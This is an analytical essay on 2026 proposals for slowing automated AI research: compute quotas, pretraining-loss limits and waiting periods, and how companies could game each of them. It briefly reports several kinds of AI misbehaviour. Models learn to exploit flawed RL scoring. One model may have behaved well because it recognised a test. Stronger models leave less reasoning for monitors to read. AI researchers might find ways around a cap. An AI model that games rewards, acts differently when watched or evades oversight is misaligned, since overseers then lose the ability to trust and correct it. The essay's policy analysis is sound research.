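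They also propose ignoring activities that use little compute. This is sensible for most office work but risky for research agents. By the earlier estimate, a thousand agents running nonstop use less than 2% of a 100,000-chip cluster, but they might contribute far more than 2% of the company's new ideas. The cap would still limit them indirectly, because it would cover the experiments they launch.

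Some customers don't allow the company to keep their transcripts. Under zero data retention, the provider does not store prompts and outputs, with exceptions that differ between providers (Robinson, 2026, *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*). OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would offer this to eligible customers for its frontier models (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *OpenAI Unveils Zero Data Retention for Frontier Models, Previews Privacy-Preserving Safety System*). The offer is meant for organisations that handle sensitive material such as health data and financial records.

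For these customers, Dean and Larsen's log would still include the account, the time, the model and the number of tokens, but not the text. An auditor could confirm that a hospital had used 40 billion tokens in two weeks, but not that the model had been processing medical records. A data supplier could use the same arrangement to conceal what it was generating. If such customers accounted for 30% of the 51% of compute that serves the public, the company would have no transcripts for about 15% of its compute, as much as the whole research cap. The auditor could check who owned the account, who paid and whether the company later bought anything from the customer. It could also require companies to count unusually large accounts without transcripts as research until the customer allowed a check.

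Legal pressure may make accounts with zero data retention less common. Robinson reports that on 3 December 2026 the US Justice Department issued guidance that has prosecutors consider whether a company can justify zero data retention. The guidance creates no new legal duties, but a customer may decide to keep records if it expects to have to explain their absence.

A customer may also be a rival laboratory. If one AI company pays another for coding agents and uses them in its own research, the seller can correctly report the compute as external inference. The buyer's compute log won't include the work, because it ran on the seller's chips. Two companies could therefore both stay within their caps while running agents for each other's research. Lifland notes that if a company were limited in which models it could use for research, auditors would have to rule out such purchases. A compute cap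 has the same gap. Dean and Larsen include the use of outside compute and the misclassification of research among their biggest worries, since either can happen without anyone deliberately lying. They want each disclosure to state explicitly that the company does neither. A stronger rule would count purchased inference in the buyer's research share, and the two companies' records could then be checked against each other.

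### Waiting for a danger threshold

*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the think tank Institute for Progress, proposes moving compute from research to customers under certain conditions rather than now. A government would first specify which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm, and set thresholds for them. Only if a company passed a threshold would the government encourage it to move resources away from that research, which could go to inference and new applications, or to making models safer and society better able to cope with them.

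This differs from the quotas in more than its timing. Fist and colleagues write about incentives and want to move talented staff as well as chips, whereas the AI Futures Project would set a legal minimum. They also classify work by its purpose, not by whether it is training or inference. Their example of a desirable application is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and building such a system requires training. A biology laboratory that trained a successor would therefore be favoured, even though it was not doing inference. The only work they would not favour is research that could dangerously speed up AI development.

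Fist and colleagues think the benefits of more advanced AI, such as new medicines, are too large to give up lightly, and they would accept progress much faster than today's as long as the risks stayed manageable. They also hope that people who disagree about how fast AI will improve can agree on a threshold for triggering the rule. Someone who expects no dangerous acceleration has little to lose from a rule that applies only if one occurs.

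It is hard to know when a company has passed the threshold. The Institute for Progress cites two conflicting measurements from the summer of 2026. Anthropic's own tests suggested that its Mythos models had started a new, steeper trend in capabilities, but Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration. If the threshold had been based on the speed of progress, the company and the regulator could each have relied on a credible measurement and reached opposite conclusions. Such a dispute could last for months while an automated laboratory kept improving its models.

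Most of the institute's practical recommendations are preparations. It wants companies to share more information about how far they have automated research, and it proposes a consortium to develop verification technology and build one fully verifiable data centre. These preparations would also help enforce a fixed quota, so the two camps can work together for some time before they have to settle their disagreement.

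The proposals may differ less in practice than they appear to. The AI Futures Project is confident only about slowing research aggressively from roughly the Automated Coder milestone, and some of its members think that doing so today would be neutral or only slightly helpful. Its August proposal would also let the government adjust the shares as models improved. Lifland sees the options as a spectrum, with a fixed cap at one end, strict conditions at the other and occasional adjustments in between. The main disagreement is about when to start a cap. Dean and Larsen want one at once, partly because companies would need time to build and test the logs before the cap mattered most.

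### Gaming the quota

Leicht doubts that limits on inputs such as compute would hold. He thinks they are popular because they seem easy to measure and agree on, but calls them "fairly easy to game". The hard cases support him because, although a company's total compute is fairly easy to measure, its research share depends on conversion rates and on judgements about the purpose of thousands of jobs. A company could reclassify jobs or buy the work from outside to lower its reported share without giving up any research.

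He also worries about what a company could do between reports, though he had quarterly reports in mind. Dean and Larsen's two-week interval would clearly be better. But in two weeks, a company that switched its whole 100,000-chip cluster to training could still do almost half of a 10^26 FLOP run. Its customers would notice at once that the service had stopped, so a cheating company would more likely divert a small share for many months, which regular audits have a better chance of catching.

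Leicht does not want governments to give up on the idea. He expects politicians to try to slow AI in the near future, and fears that without a better plan they will choose something crude, such as closing a laboratory or ordering companies to put all their compute into external inference. He would prepare input limits, safety standards and speed limits, and use them in sequence. Dean and Larsen could accept much of this, since their disclosures could support all three.

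Lifland has another reason to cap research as a whole and not only the largest training runs. If a government only delays the runs, researchers keep finding better methods. Once the government approves a run, the company can use all of those methods at once, and the resulting model may be a much bigger jump than regulators are used to. A cap on experiments slows the build-up of unused methods. Researchers can still come up with ideas, but most new ideas in AI need testing on a lot of chips before anyone knows whether they work.

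Quotas would also affect companies unequally. Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might move more of its compute from research to inference, and Leicht mentions a cynical explanation, that Meta is better at distributing products than at making breakthroughs. A company that already spends 25% of its compute on capabilities research would have to cut that share by only five percentage points to meet a 20% cap, while the company in Dean and Larsen's example would have to cut it by 46. Laboratories with few customers would struggle most, because they would have too little demand to use the freed chips for inference and might have to rent them to other companies.

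The AI Futures Project points out that a government could hardly use a quota to punish a company it disliked if the percentage were the same for every company. That would be easier under rules that depend on an official's judgement of how dangerous a company is. A company could still bribe officials to ignore its violations, but a research share well above the limit would be hard to explain away.

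The group thinks limits on risk itself would be better than a fixed share if a government could apply them competently. Another alternative is to restrict which models may do AI research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge compute caps to be about as good as this restriction or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because the cap slows progress immediately and the restriction has more effect later.

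The most common objection to any American quota is that China could catch up. The AI Futures Project puts the US lead at four to eight months. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely, because Chinese developers rely heavily on American models and methods. A cap that delayed American progress by a year could use up much of the lead, although the capped companies would keep improving in the meantime. The group answers that the United States could speed up again if China were about to overtake it. The chips would be available, since a company can move them from customers back to research within a day or so. They would also be available to a company that decided on its own to abandon the quota.

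## Limits on the model or its use in research, in place of limits on compute

A quota on research compute depends on how a company says it uses its chips. In November 2026, senior figures at two AI companies proposed limits that don't depend on this. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to agree on how good a model may become in pretraining. Amodei wants a company to wait for some time after training a model before using it to help build the next one. Under either rule, a company could buy any number of chips and divide them between research and customers however it liked.

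By then the size of a training run had become a poor guide to what a model could do. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the views of Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that he thinks a company might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in one run, even if it set no limit on its own research. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that McCandlish has since clarified that his figure of less than 10^26 FLOP for most of the year's Claude models includes reinforcement learning (RL). About 8,000 H100s can perform 10^26 FLOP in a year, so backslashN worries that Plan A's inspectors would have to find much smaller clusters than the plan assumes. A limit on the model itself would apply however little compute was used to make it.

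### How to measure pretraining loss

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes perplexity, or the equivalent pretraining loss, as a measure that all developers could share. To find it, a company sets aside some text that the model has never trained on. The model reads this text and, at each point, gives a probability to every token that could come next. The company records p, the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and calculates:

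- loss = the average of −ln(p) over all the tokens
- perplexity = e^loss

Suppose that, at three points in a text, a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The values of −ln(p) are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22. The loss is their mean, 0.77, and the perplexity is 2.15. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

Pachocki cares about prediction because he thinks that most of a model's intelligence comes from it, and that later training mainly puts to use what pretraining produced. Loss also has practical advantages as a basis for a limit. It sums up broad ability in one number, and it keeps falling after models get full marks on ordinary tests. A company can also measure it before RL begins, when the model has not yet learnt to act as an agent.

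### OpenAI's curve and the limits Pachocki proposes

OpenAI published the loss of 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on text from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761, and a model that OpenAI had not released by November reached 0.732. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model assigned to the right token rose from about 40% with GPT-4o to 48% with the unreleased model.

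Some of the acceleration may come from how OpenAI measured it. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ord suspects this and that OpenAI admits its test text is small. Newer models also train on more code, which would help them on a test made of code. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) compares open-weight models on web text, code and other material, and finds that the choice of text makes little difference to how loss relates to ability. This makes the worry about code less serious, though it can't rule out an error in OpenAI's own test.

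Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be. If the loss keeps falling at the 2026 rate, OpenAI's unreleased model is about two and a half months away from 0.70. At the earlier rate, it would be almost a year and a half away.

Pachocki had already called for coordinated limits in September (Mink, *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*). The November proposal is more specific. Developers would agree on a first limit, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and promise not to cross it until they reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Developers would then agree on a second limit and milestone.

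He names four difficulties with this, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, summarise:

- Losses are hard to compare across companies.
- A given loss doesn't correspond to any particular test result on which a regulator could act.
- Loss leaves out progress made after pretraining.
- Nobody knows how low the loss can go.

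Losses are hard to compare across companies partly because their models divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026) explains in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models divide the same text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. If the values of −ln(p) for a passage add up to 9 with either company's model, and one company splits the passage into 10 tokens, its loss is 0.90. If the other splits it into 13, its loss is 0.69, which would be inside Pachocki's danger zone, although its model predicts the passage no better. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would correct this, and an outside body could give every company the same test text. Larsen and his co-authors think that would be fairly easy.

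A more serious problem for anyone choosing the limit is that loss isn't linked to particular abilities. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Developers could still set a limit just below the loss of today's best models, but that would be a decision to stop for now and wouldn't show that a loss of 0.73 is safe and 0.70 isn't.

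### Anthropic's curve and the case of GPT-4o and o3

Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. They fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for three successive Sonnet models in 2024 and early 2025. The best released model, Fable 5.2, has a loss of 0.237, and an internal model from November has a loss of 0.225. Anthropic uses its own test text and units, so only the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared, as Kaplan cautions and Faisal (2026) repeats in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

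Kaplan regards loss as an excellent research tool, for instance for forecasting how strong a model will be. He sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit, and the most important is that it doesn't register what a model gains from RL. To show this, he set the losses beside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Some of the pairs, as 机器之心 gives them, are:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
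|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by 0.002 in loss but by 22 points in capability. The best models have improved by about 16.6 points a year on Epoch AI's index, so if the two scales match, the capability gap equals about 16 months of progress. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gap to reinforcement learning.

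If developers had agreed on a limit of 0.89, they would have had to give up GPT-4.5 but could have built o3, which scores 12 points higher. In Anthropic's figures, the August model likewise has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but a slightly lower score. Faisal quotes Kaplan's explanation that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A regulator who wants to keep models below some level of ability needs an upper bound.

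This criticism is a little unfair to Pachocki, who himself lists progress outside pretraining as a difficulty and also wants limits based on "other measurements". But the criticism does show that the limits would have to rely heavily on those other measurements.

### How a company could make its loss look worse

Kaplan's second drawback is that a company could raise its measured loss while giving up almost nothing, since customers don't pay for a low loss and nobody inside the company needs one. By contrast, a company that wanted a low score on the capabilities index would have to sell a worse product or lie about its tests.

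Larsen and his co-authors give an extreme example. A model that never writes the letter Z could be extremely capable, but whenever Z came up in the test text, p would be 0 and the loss infinite. An auditor would notice that at once. *Perplexity* also depends on how confident a model is, and *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that the more accurate of two models doesn't always have the lower perplexity. A company could therefore spread its model's probabilities more evenly, which would raise the loss on text the model predicts well without changing which token it ranks first. An auditor could probably reverse this by sharpening the probabilities before the test.

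Kaplan's examples are harder to call cheating. Companies usually make smaller and smaller adjustments to a model's parameters towards the end of pretraining, and a different schedule can leave the loss higher without harming the model that comes out of RL. A company might also have good technical reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once, or to write text by a method that doesn't produce tokens one after another. Auditors would have to read the training code and data to judge these choices, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

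### Why a limit on pretraining leads back to inference

If a company can't improve its pretraining, it will look for progress in RL, and OpenAI's history suggests it could find a lot. Mowshowitz notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved greatly in that time, mostly through post-training and longer reasoning, so a loss limit set just below GPT-4's level would have stopped little of the improvement. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) described the same shift while it was happening. Companies were reportedly struggling to get more out of pretraining, but capabilities kept improving.

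Ivanov tried to measure the effect with 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, using a simple formula to predict each model's score on the capabilities index from its loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year. On these figures, a cap on loss would cut the speed of progress by about half at most. The estimate of the share of the original speed that would remain ranged from 35% to 75%.

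The estimate could be wrong in either direction for the leading companies. With pretraining capped, they would put more money and people into RL, so progress at a fixed loss might speed up. But developers of open-weight models can learn from stronger closed models, while the leading companies have nobody ahead of them. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to these companies, but half is a reasonable first guess.

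More RL training requires more inference, and *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, 2025) gives a rough idea of how much. Late in pretraining, a model can learn about 3 bits of information from each token. In RL on pass-or-fail tasks, it learns at most one bit from a whole attempt, which may take 10,000 tokens, or a million for a long agent task. That is between 30,000 and 3 million times less per token. Partial credit would narrow the gap, and a bit about how to finish a task may be more useful than a bit about the wording of an old web page. But a company that relies on RL still has to generate an enormous amount of text.

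To limit that as well, a regulator would need a measure for RL other than pretraining loss. RL trains a model to succeed at tasks, so the finished model may predict ordinary text worse than before, even though it is more capable. The regulator could count the compute used for RL, but the count would have to include rollouts, which a company can generate on the chips that serve its customers. A company could also shift the boundary between pretraining and RL. Kaplan points out that it could add ordinary next-token prediction to the RL stage, after the official measurement of loss.

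The third drawback he names is that this shift could make models less safe. Anthropic has thousands of RL environments, which are sets of tasks and scoring rules. If the scoring in one of them has a flaw, heavy training teaches the model to exploit it. Faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents. A smaller pretrained model with more RL might therefore behave worse than a larger one with less.

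Kaplan's evidence comes from four Claude models that went through post-training together. In an automated audit, where a lower score means less misbehaviour, the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19. Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2, the strongest, scored 2.67. Four models is a very small sample, and Kaplan concedes that Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better only for the test.

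Some evidence also supports Pachocki's side. OpenAI has found that models with a lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan accepts this but expects better pretraining to produce better monitors too. Neither company has shown which effect is larger, so it is unclear whether a limit on pretraining alone would reduce the danger or only change its source.

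### What Kaplan and the AI Futures Project would do instead

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also have companies score a model's capabilities after all training, test whether it can evade the systems that monitor it, and track how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside each company would check the results, including those for unreleased models.

A score taken after training would have ranked o3 above GPT-4.5 without requiring the company to separate pretraining from RL. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. The score also depends on how much inference the evaluators allow. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration but OpenAI's in the configuration available to the public.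 A legal limit would have to fix one setting for everyone. The limit would also take effect late, because a company learns the score only when it already has the model.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover analysed a simple version of Pachocki's idea, in which companies train no model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They think it is good, but not as good as other proposals for pacing AI. They worry, among other things, that today's pretrained models may already be strong enough for RL alone to turn them into superhuman AI researchers, which could then find ways around the cap.

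Their other main worry is that unused methods would build up, which is also Lifland's objection to rules that only delay training runs. Someone who had never accepted the limit could also get those methods through theft or a leak. The group would support a loss limit much more strongly if it came with restrictions on research into pretraining methods. But such restrictions would need a definition of that research, so regulators would have to classify experiments, which a loss limit was supposed to avoid.

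Even without that, the group thinks that a delay is worth having and that developers could amend a flawed standard as they learnt how companies gamed it. It wants a neutral third party to run the system, but Pachocki's proposal doesn't name one.

### A waiting period before a model helps to build the next

The speed limit in Amodei's essay of 30 November is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement. After training a new frontier model, a company would have to wait before using it for AI research. Anthropic's voluntary wait is 14 days, and the law Amodei proposes would require 60 to 90 days. Evaluators could test the model during the wait, and Kaplan suggests using his measurements then.

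The rule restricts one internal use of inference for a limited time. It sets no cap on compute, and the company may train other models and serve its customers during that time.

The length of the wait matters a great deal. If every model helped to build the next, a 14-day wait would still allow a chain of 26 models a year, and training time would be the constraint. A 90-day wait would allow four. Anthropic's chart contains internal models from August, September and November 2026. If those dates are when training ended, a 60-day wait would have left Anthropic's researchers with the September model in early December. A 90-day wait would probably have left them with the August model, which scores 10.5 points lower than November's. A fixed wait withholds more capability when models improve faster, whereas a fixed quota on research compute has most of its effect early on.

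In the same essay, Amodei separately announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks and focus on alignment research and on protecting its models' weights from theft. This delays one training run but does not reduce the company's computing capacity. In six weeks, the 100,000-chip cluster from the earlier examples could do about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP of other work, including RL on an existing model. Kaplan's own objection to limits on pretraining also applies, since researchers can spend the time finding better ways to train, as Lorica notes.

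### What an inspector would still have to classify

To enforce the waiting period, somebody has to decide when a model counts as new. During RL, every update changes the weights, as happened with Beam for four weeks. If every update restarted the waiting period, the company could never use a model it was still improving, but if small updates didn't count, it could upgrade an older model bit by bit and never wait. A law could restart the waiting period whenever a model gained a certain number of points on a capability index, but a company that controls the tests could keep the gain from each upgrade just under that number.

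It is also unclear which work helps to build the next model. Using a model as an agent to write training code clearly does. But a new model can also generate synthetic data, score another model's rollouts or serve as the teacher in distillation, and all of these are inference whose output is used to train a later model. A strict rule would forbid these uses during the waiting period and still let evaluators and safety researchers run the model. Westover and Sheffield want a definition of capabilities work on which reasonable experts would largely agree. Their suggestion to ignore activities that need little compute would not work here, because research agents need little compute and are what the waiting period is meant to restrict.

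Another gap is that a company could release its new model to customers on the first day of the wait. A rival could then use it for research immediately, and the company's own staff could do the same through ordinary accounts. The law would have to forbid anyone from using the model for AI research during those weeks, or delay the release as well.

The records would be simpler than those for a quota. An inspector would need to learn only which model did each research job and when, without converting H20s into H100s or estimating what share of the compute went to research. A company can enforce much of this itself by keeping the new model off its research systems, and evaluators with employee-like access could check whether it had. Anthropic already publishes an estimate of how much of its AI research is done by AI, and evaluators could compare that figure by model during a wait. But they would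 be looking for any use at all, and a few hours of help from the new model could give researchers an idea that they then carried out with the old one.

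## The incentive to build capacity and call it inference

The research quotas, like Pachocki's and Amodei's proposals, let companies keep building data centres for inference, and most of the chips in them could later train models. Some rules might give companies an extra reason to build. No large AI company has yet had to obey a binding limit of this kind, so we can only reason about how strong that incentive would be. There is better evidence on how companies divide their compute now and how quickly they add to it.

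### How companies divide their compute

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference, so research took about 74% of the combined amount. The figures come from documents that investors received that September and are partly projections. They probably exclude Microsoft's spending on running OpenAI's models in its own products. In 2025 the split was roughly even, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI notes that Anthropic still spent more than half of its compute budget on research and training that year.

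The share of OpenAI's compute used for research fell by about a third, but the amount grew. Epoch AI estimates that the company had 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million a year later. If each year's split applies to those totals, research compute rose from about 285,000 to 870,000, roughly threefold. Research spending rose less, from $5 billion to about $8 billion, partly because annual spending includes the months when OpenAI had fewer chips. This shows that a company can give research a much smaller share of its compute and still do more of it, though it doesn't test a quota, since no regulator had set one.

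Most research compute goes to work other than the final training runs of released models, according to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. A limit on those runs alone would therefore miss most of a company's research compute as well as its inference.

### How fast capacity is growing

Juniewicz and You (2026) report in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The total stock, which includes chips sold earlier, can grow at a different rate for a while, but its growth rate will approach that of sales if sales keep growing steadily. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that in 2025 the world's stock about tripled and OpenAI's compute quadrupled.

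Inference capacity is growing faster still. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li compares this growth with a 2.6-fold increase in computing power measured in 8-bit arithmetic. Li's figure is for agents, and newer chips can improve at running them by much more than their arithmetic speed suggests. H100-equivalents count only arithmetic, so a quota in those units would not capture the difference. After a year of such growth, a company that used its whole research share for rollouts could generate 4.6 times as many, even though its research compute measured in H100-equivalents had grown only 2.6-fold.

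Companies seldom say that a new site is for inference alone. Anthropic's announcement of its expanded agreement with Amazon says the deal includes more inference in Asia and Europe, but also calls Amazon its primary training provider. In May 2026 Anthropic rented Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that xAI, now part of SpaceX, had used for its own models. The deal covers roughly 220,000 GPUs for both training and inference, according to IDC's *Anthropic, SpaceXAI, and the New Compute Race in AI* (2026). Anthropic has also built software that assigns jobs to chips across its cloud providers, according to its stock market prospectus, as reported in Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). A company with such software has little need to decide what a site is for before it opens.

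### What a percentage cap rewards

Suppose that a law lets a company use at most 15% of its compute for capabilities research, as in Dean and Larsen's estimate of a year's delay. A company at the limit that wants one more unit of research then needs

1 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 6.7 units of new capacity,

and has to use the other 5.7 for something else, such as serving customers.

For their example company, the cut from 66% is a factor of 4.4. With total capacity growing 2.5-fold a year, research returns to its old level after

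ln(4.4) ÷ ln(2.5) ≈ 1.6 years, or about 19 months.

At the fourfold annual growth OpenAI managed, it would take about 13 months. The cap would still matter after that, because without it the company would by then be doing 4.4 times as much research. As long as the cap doesn't change how much the company builds, the company would stay 19 months behind where it would have been.

A cap on the absolute amount of research compute has a different effect. The table shows a company that starts with a million H100-equivalents, 660,000 of them used for research, and grows 2.5-fold a year.

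| Years after the cap starts | Total capacity | Research allowed by a 15% cap | Research allowed by a fixed cap | Fixed cap as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 150,000 | 150,000 | 15% |
| 1 | 2.5 million | 375,000 | 150,000 | 6% |
| 2 | 6.3 million | 940,000 | 150,000 | 2.4% |
| 3 | 15.6 million | 2.3 million | 150,000 | 1% |

A percentage cap can also change how much a company wants to build. Let c be the yearly cost of one unit of capacity, r what the unit earns from customers after other expenses, and v what a unit of research is worth to the company. Under a fixed cap that the company has already reached, new chips can only serve customers, so it builds if r is greater than c. Under a 15% cap, it builds if

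0.85 × r + 0.15 × v > c.

If research is worth three times its cost, this holds whenever r is above about 0.65 × c. The company would build data centres that lose up to 35 cents on every dollar spent serving customers, because each one comes with permission to do more research. If research were worth more than 6.7 times its cost, the company would gain by building even if it gave the inference away.

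Nobody outside the companies knows v, but it may well be high. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. A cut of three quarters would probably also raise the value of the next unit of research, since the company would drop its least promising experiments first.

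A company would not necessarily build more under a percentage cap than under no rule. Without a rule, it can add one unit for research and skip the other 5.7. The cap makes research more expensive, so a company with weak demand from customers might do less of it. It is clearer that a percentage cap gives a company more reason to build than a fixed cap does.

### Whose chips count towards the total

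A company could also raise its allowance without buying chips, by counting more inference as its own. Microsoft, Amazon and Google run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on their cloud services, and the AI company may have no power to move those chips to research. Epoch AI thinks the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models might equal up to about 25% of OpenAI's own fleet. With 1.74 million H100-equivalents, OpenAI could use about 261,000 for research under a 15% cap. Counting Microsoft's chips as well would raise that to about 327,000.

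The same choice matters much more for Google, which owned roughly five million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, used perhaps 1.6 million. A 15% cap would allow the laboratory about 240,000 if the law counted only its own compute, but 750,000 if it counted everything Google owned, including chips that rank advertisements or that other firms rent. Counting everything would give independent laboratories a reason to merge with a cloud company. A regulator can avoid this by counting only chips that the laboratory controls, but even Epoch AI has trouble separating DeepMind's compute from the rest of Google's.

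A company can also relabel individual jobs, by recording rollouts or data generation as customer service. These jobs can use a lot of compute. Epoch AI gives the example of Microsoft's phi-4, for which generating synthetic data took about a quarter of the pretraining compute budget. Phi-4 learned partly from text written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, so one company's inference became another's training data. Epoch AI calls phi-4 a rather extreme case, and nobody was evading a quota.

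### What convertible capacity is worth

Suppose that a company has 500,000 H100-equivalents serving customers and switches all of them to training for 30 days. At 40% utilisation they perform

500,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took about the same amount. If the company had kept to a 15% cap on those chips and used its whole allowance for that run, the run would have taken 200 days.

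The 40% assumption is fairly generous. Epoch AI assumed 15% to 35% for pretraining and 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning (RL) when it estimated Chinese developers' spending. At those rates, the 30 days would yield 1.9 to 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP of pretraining, or 0.6 to 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP of RL. Even the low end for pretraining is almost twice California's threshold.

Half a million H100-equivalents is less than a third of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. It would also fit on one site. The largest data centre Epoch AI lists, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 700,000. These capacities are estimated from power figures and satellite images, and the switch to training is hypothetical.

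The chips keep this value while they serve customers. Renting 500,000 H100s at $2 an hour each costs about $8.8 billion a year, which would be expensive for an idle reserve. If customers' payments cover that cost, the company gets the reserve for free. It can sincerely call the site an inference data centre and still have the option of a very large training run.

### What happens when an agreement ends

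Suppose two countries agree to limit research for three years while both keep building for inference, and then the agreement collapses. The company in the table has 15.6 million H100-equivalents by then. If it returns 66% of them to research, it has 10.3 million for research within days. Under a 15% cap, that is 4.4 times what it had for research the day before. Under the fixed cap, it is almost 70 times as much, or more than four and a half years of growth at the usual pace. Any training methods that researchers had thought of but could not test would add to the jump.

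Both versions end with the same 10.3 million, but under the fixed cap the jump starts from weaker models, and the public and regulators would have less experience of what comes next. A planned ending could avoid most of this by raising the limit in steps. The worry is mainly about an unplanned ending, in which each side expects the other to convert its data centres and hurries to do it first.

In their scenario *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues address the incentive to stockpile capacity with what they call mutually assured compute destruction. Each country could destroy the other's data centres, so a government would have less to gain from stockpiling.

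The attack would have to come soon after the switch, though. After 30 days, the training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would be complete and the country could have copied the model elsewhere. The attacker would also have to attack sites that only serve customers, unless it was sure that nobody could convert them to training. Hospitals and businesses that relied on those sites would then lose service.

The losses would also be unequal. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If both countries lost all of it, the United States would lose about seven times as much as China. China might find that outcome tolerable, which would make its threat more believable and the United States less willing to accept the arrangement. The threat also wouldn't enforce a limit inside one country,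 since the US government isn't going to bomb one of its own data centres because the owner exceeded a quota. A domestic rule would have to rely on fines and the power to switch off chips.

### Reasons to build that have nothing to do with evasion

Serving customers pays well enough to explain much of the data centre construction. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on compute, Forlini reports. The compute figure includes research, so the return on serving alone must have been higher. In the third quarter, the ratio of revenue to compute and infrastructure costs fell to 1.72, which Anthropic blamed mainly on expensive short-term capacity, according to Sacra. These figures are averages, so a new data centre could earn less than existing ones.

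In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Sevilla (2026) finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them. By May 2026, the price of renting a GPU had risen by about 30% since the start of the year, according to Epoch AI. A regulator therefore can't treat a large new inference site as a sign of cheating, because a company with no interest in training would build one too.

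Building too much capacity is dangerous for the company itself. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports Amodei's view that there is "no hedge on earth" against buying too much compute, and that he would rather lose some customers for a while. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic has committed itself to between $542 billion and $567 billion of future compute and infrastructure, while its customers can leave at any time. This is good evidence that companies don't treat spare capacity as free. Under a limit, though, such commitments could also encourage training, because a company that still has to pay for its chips after its customers leave will look for another use for them, and training is the obvious one.

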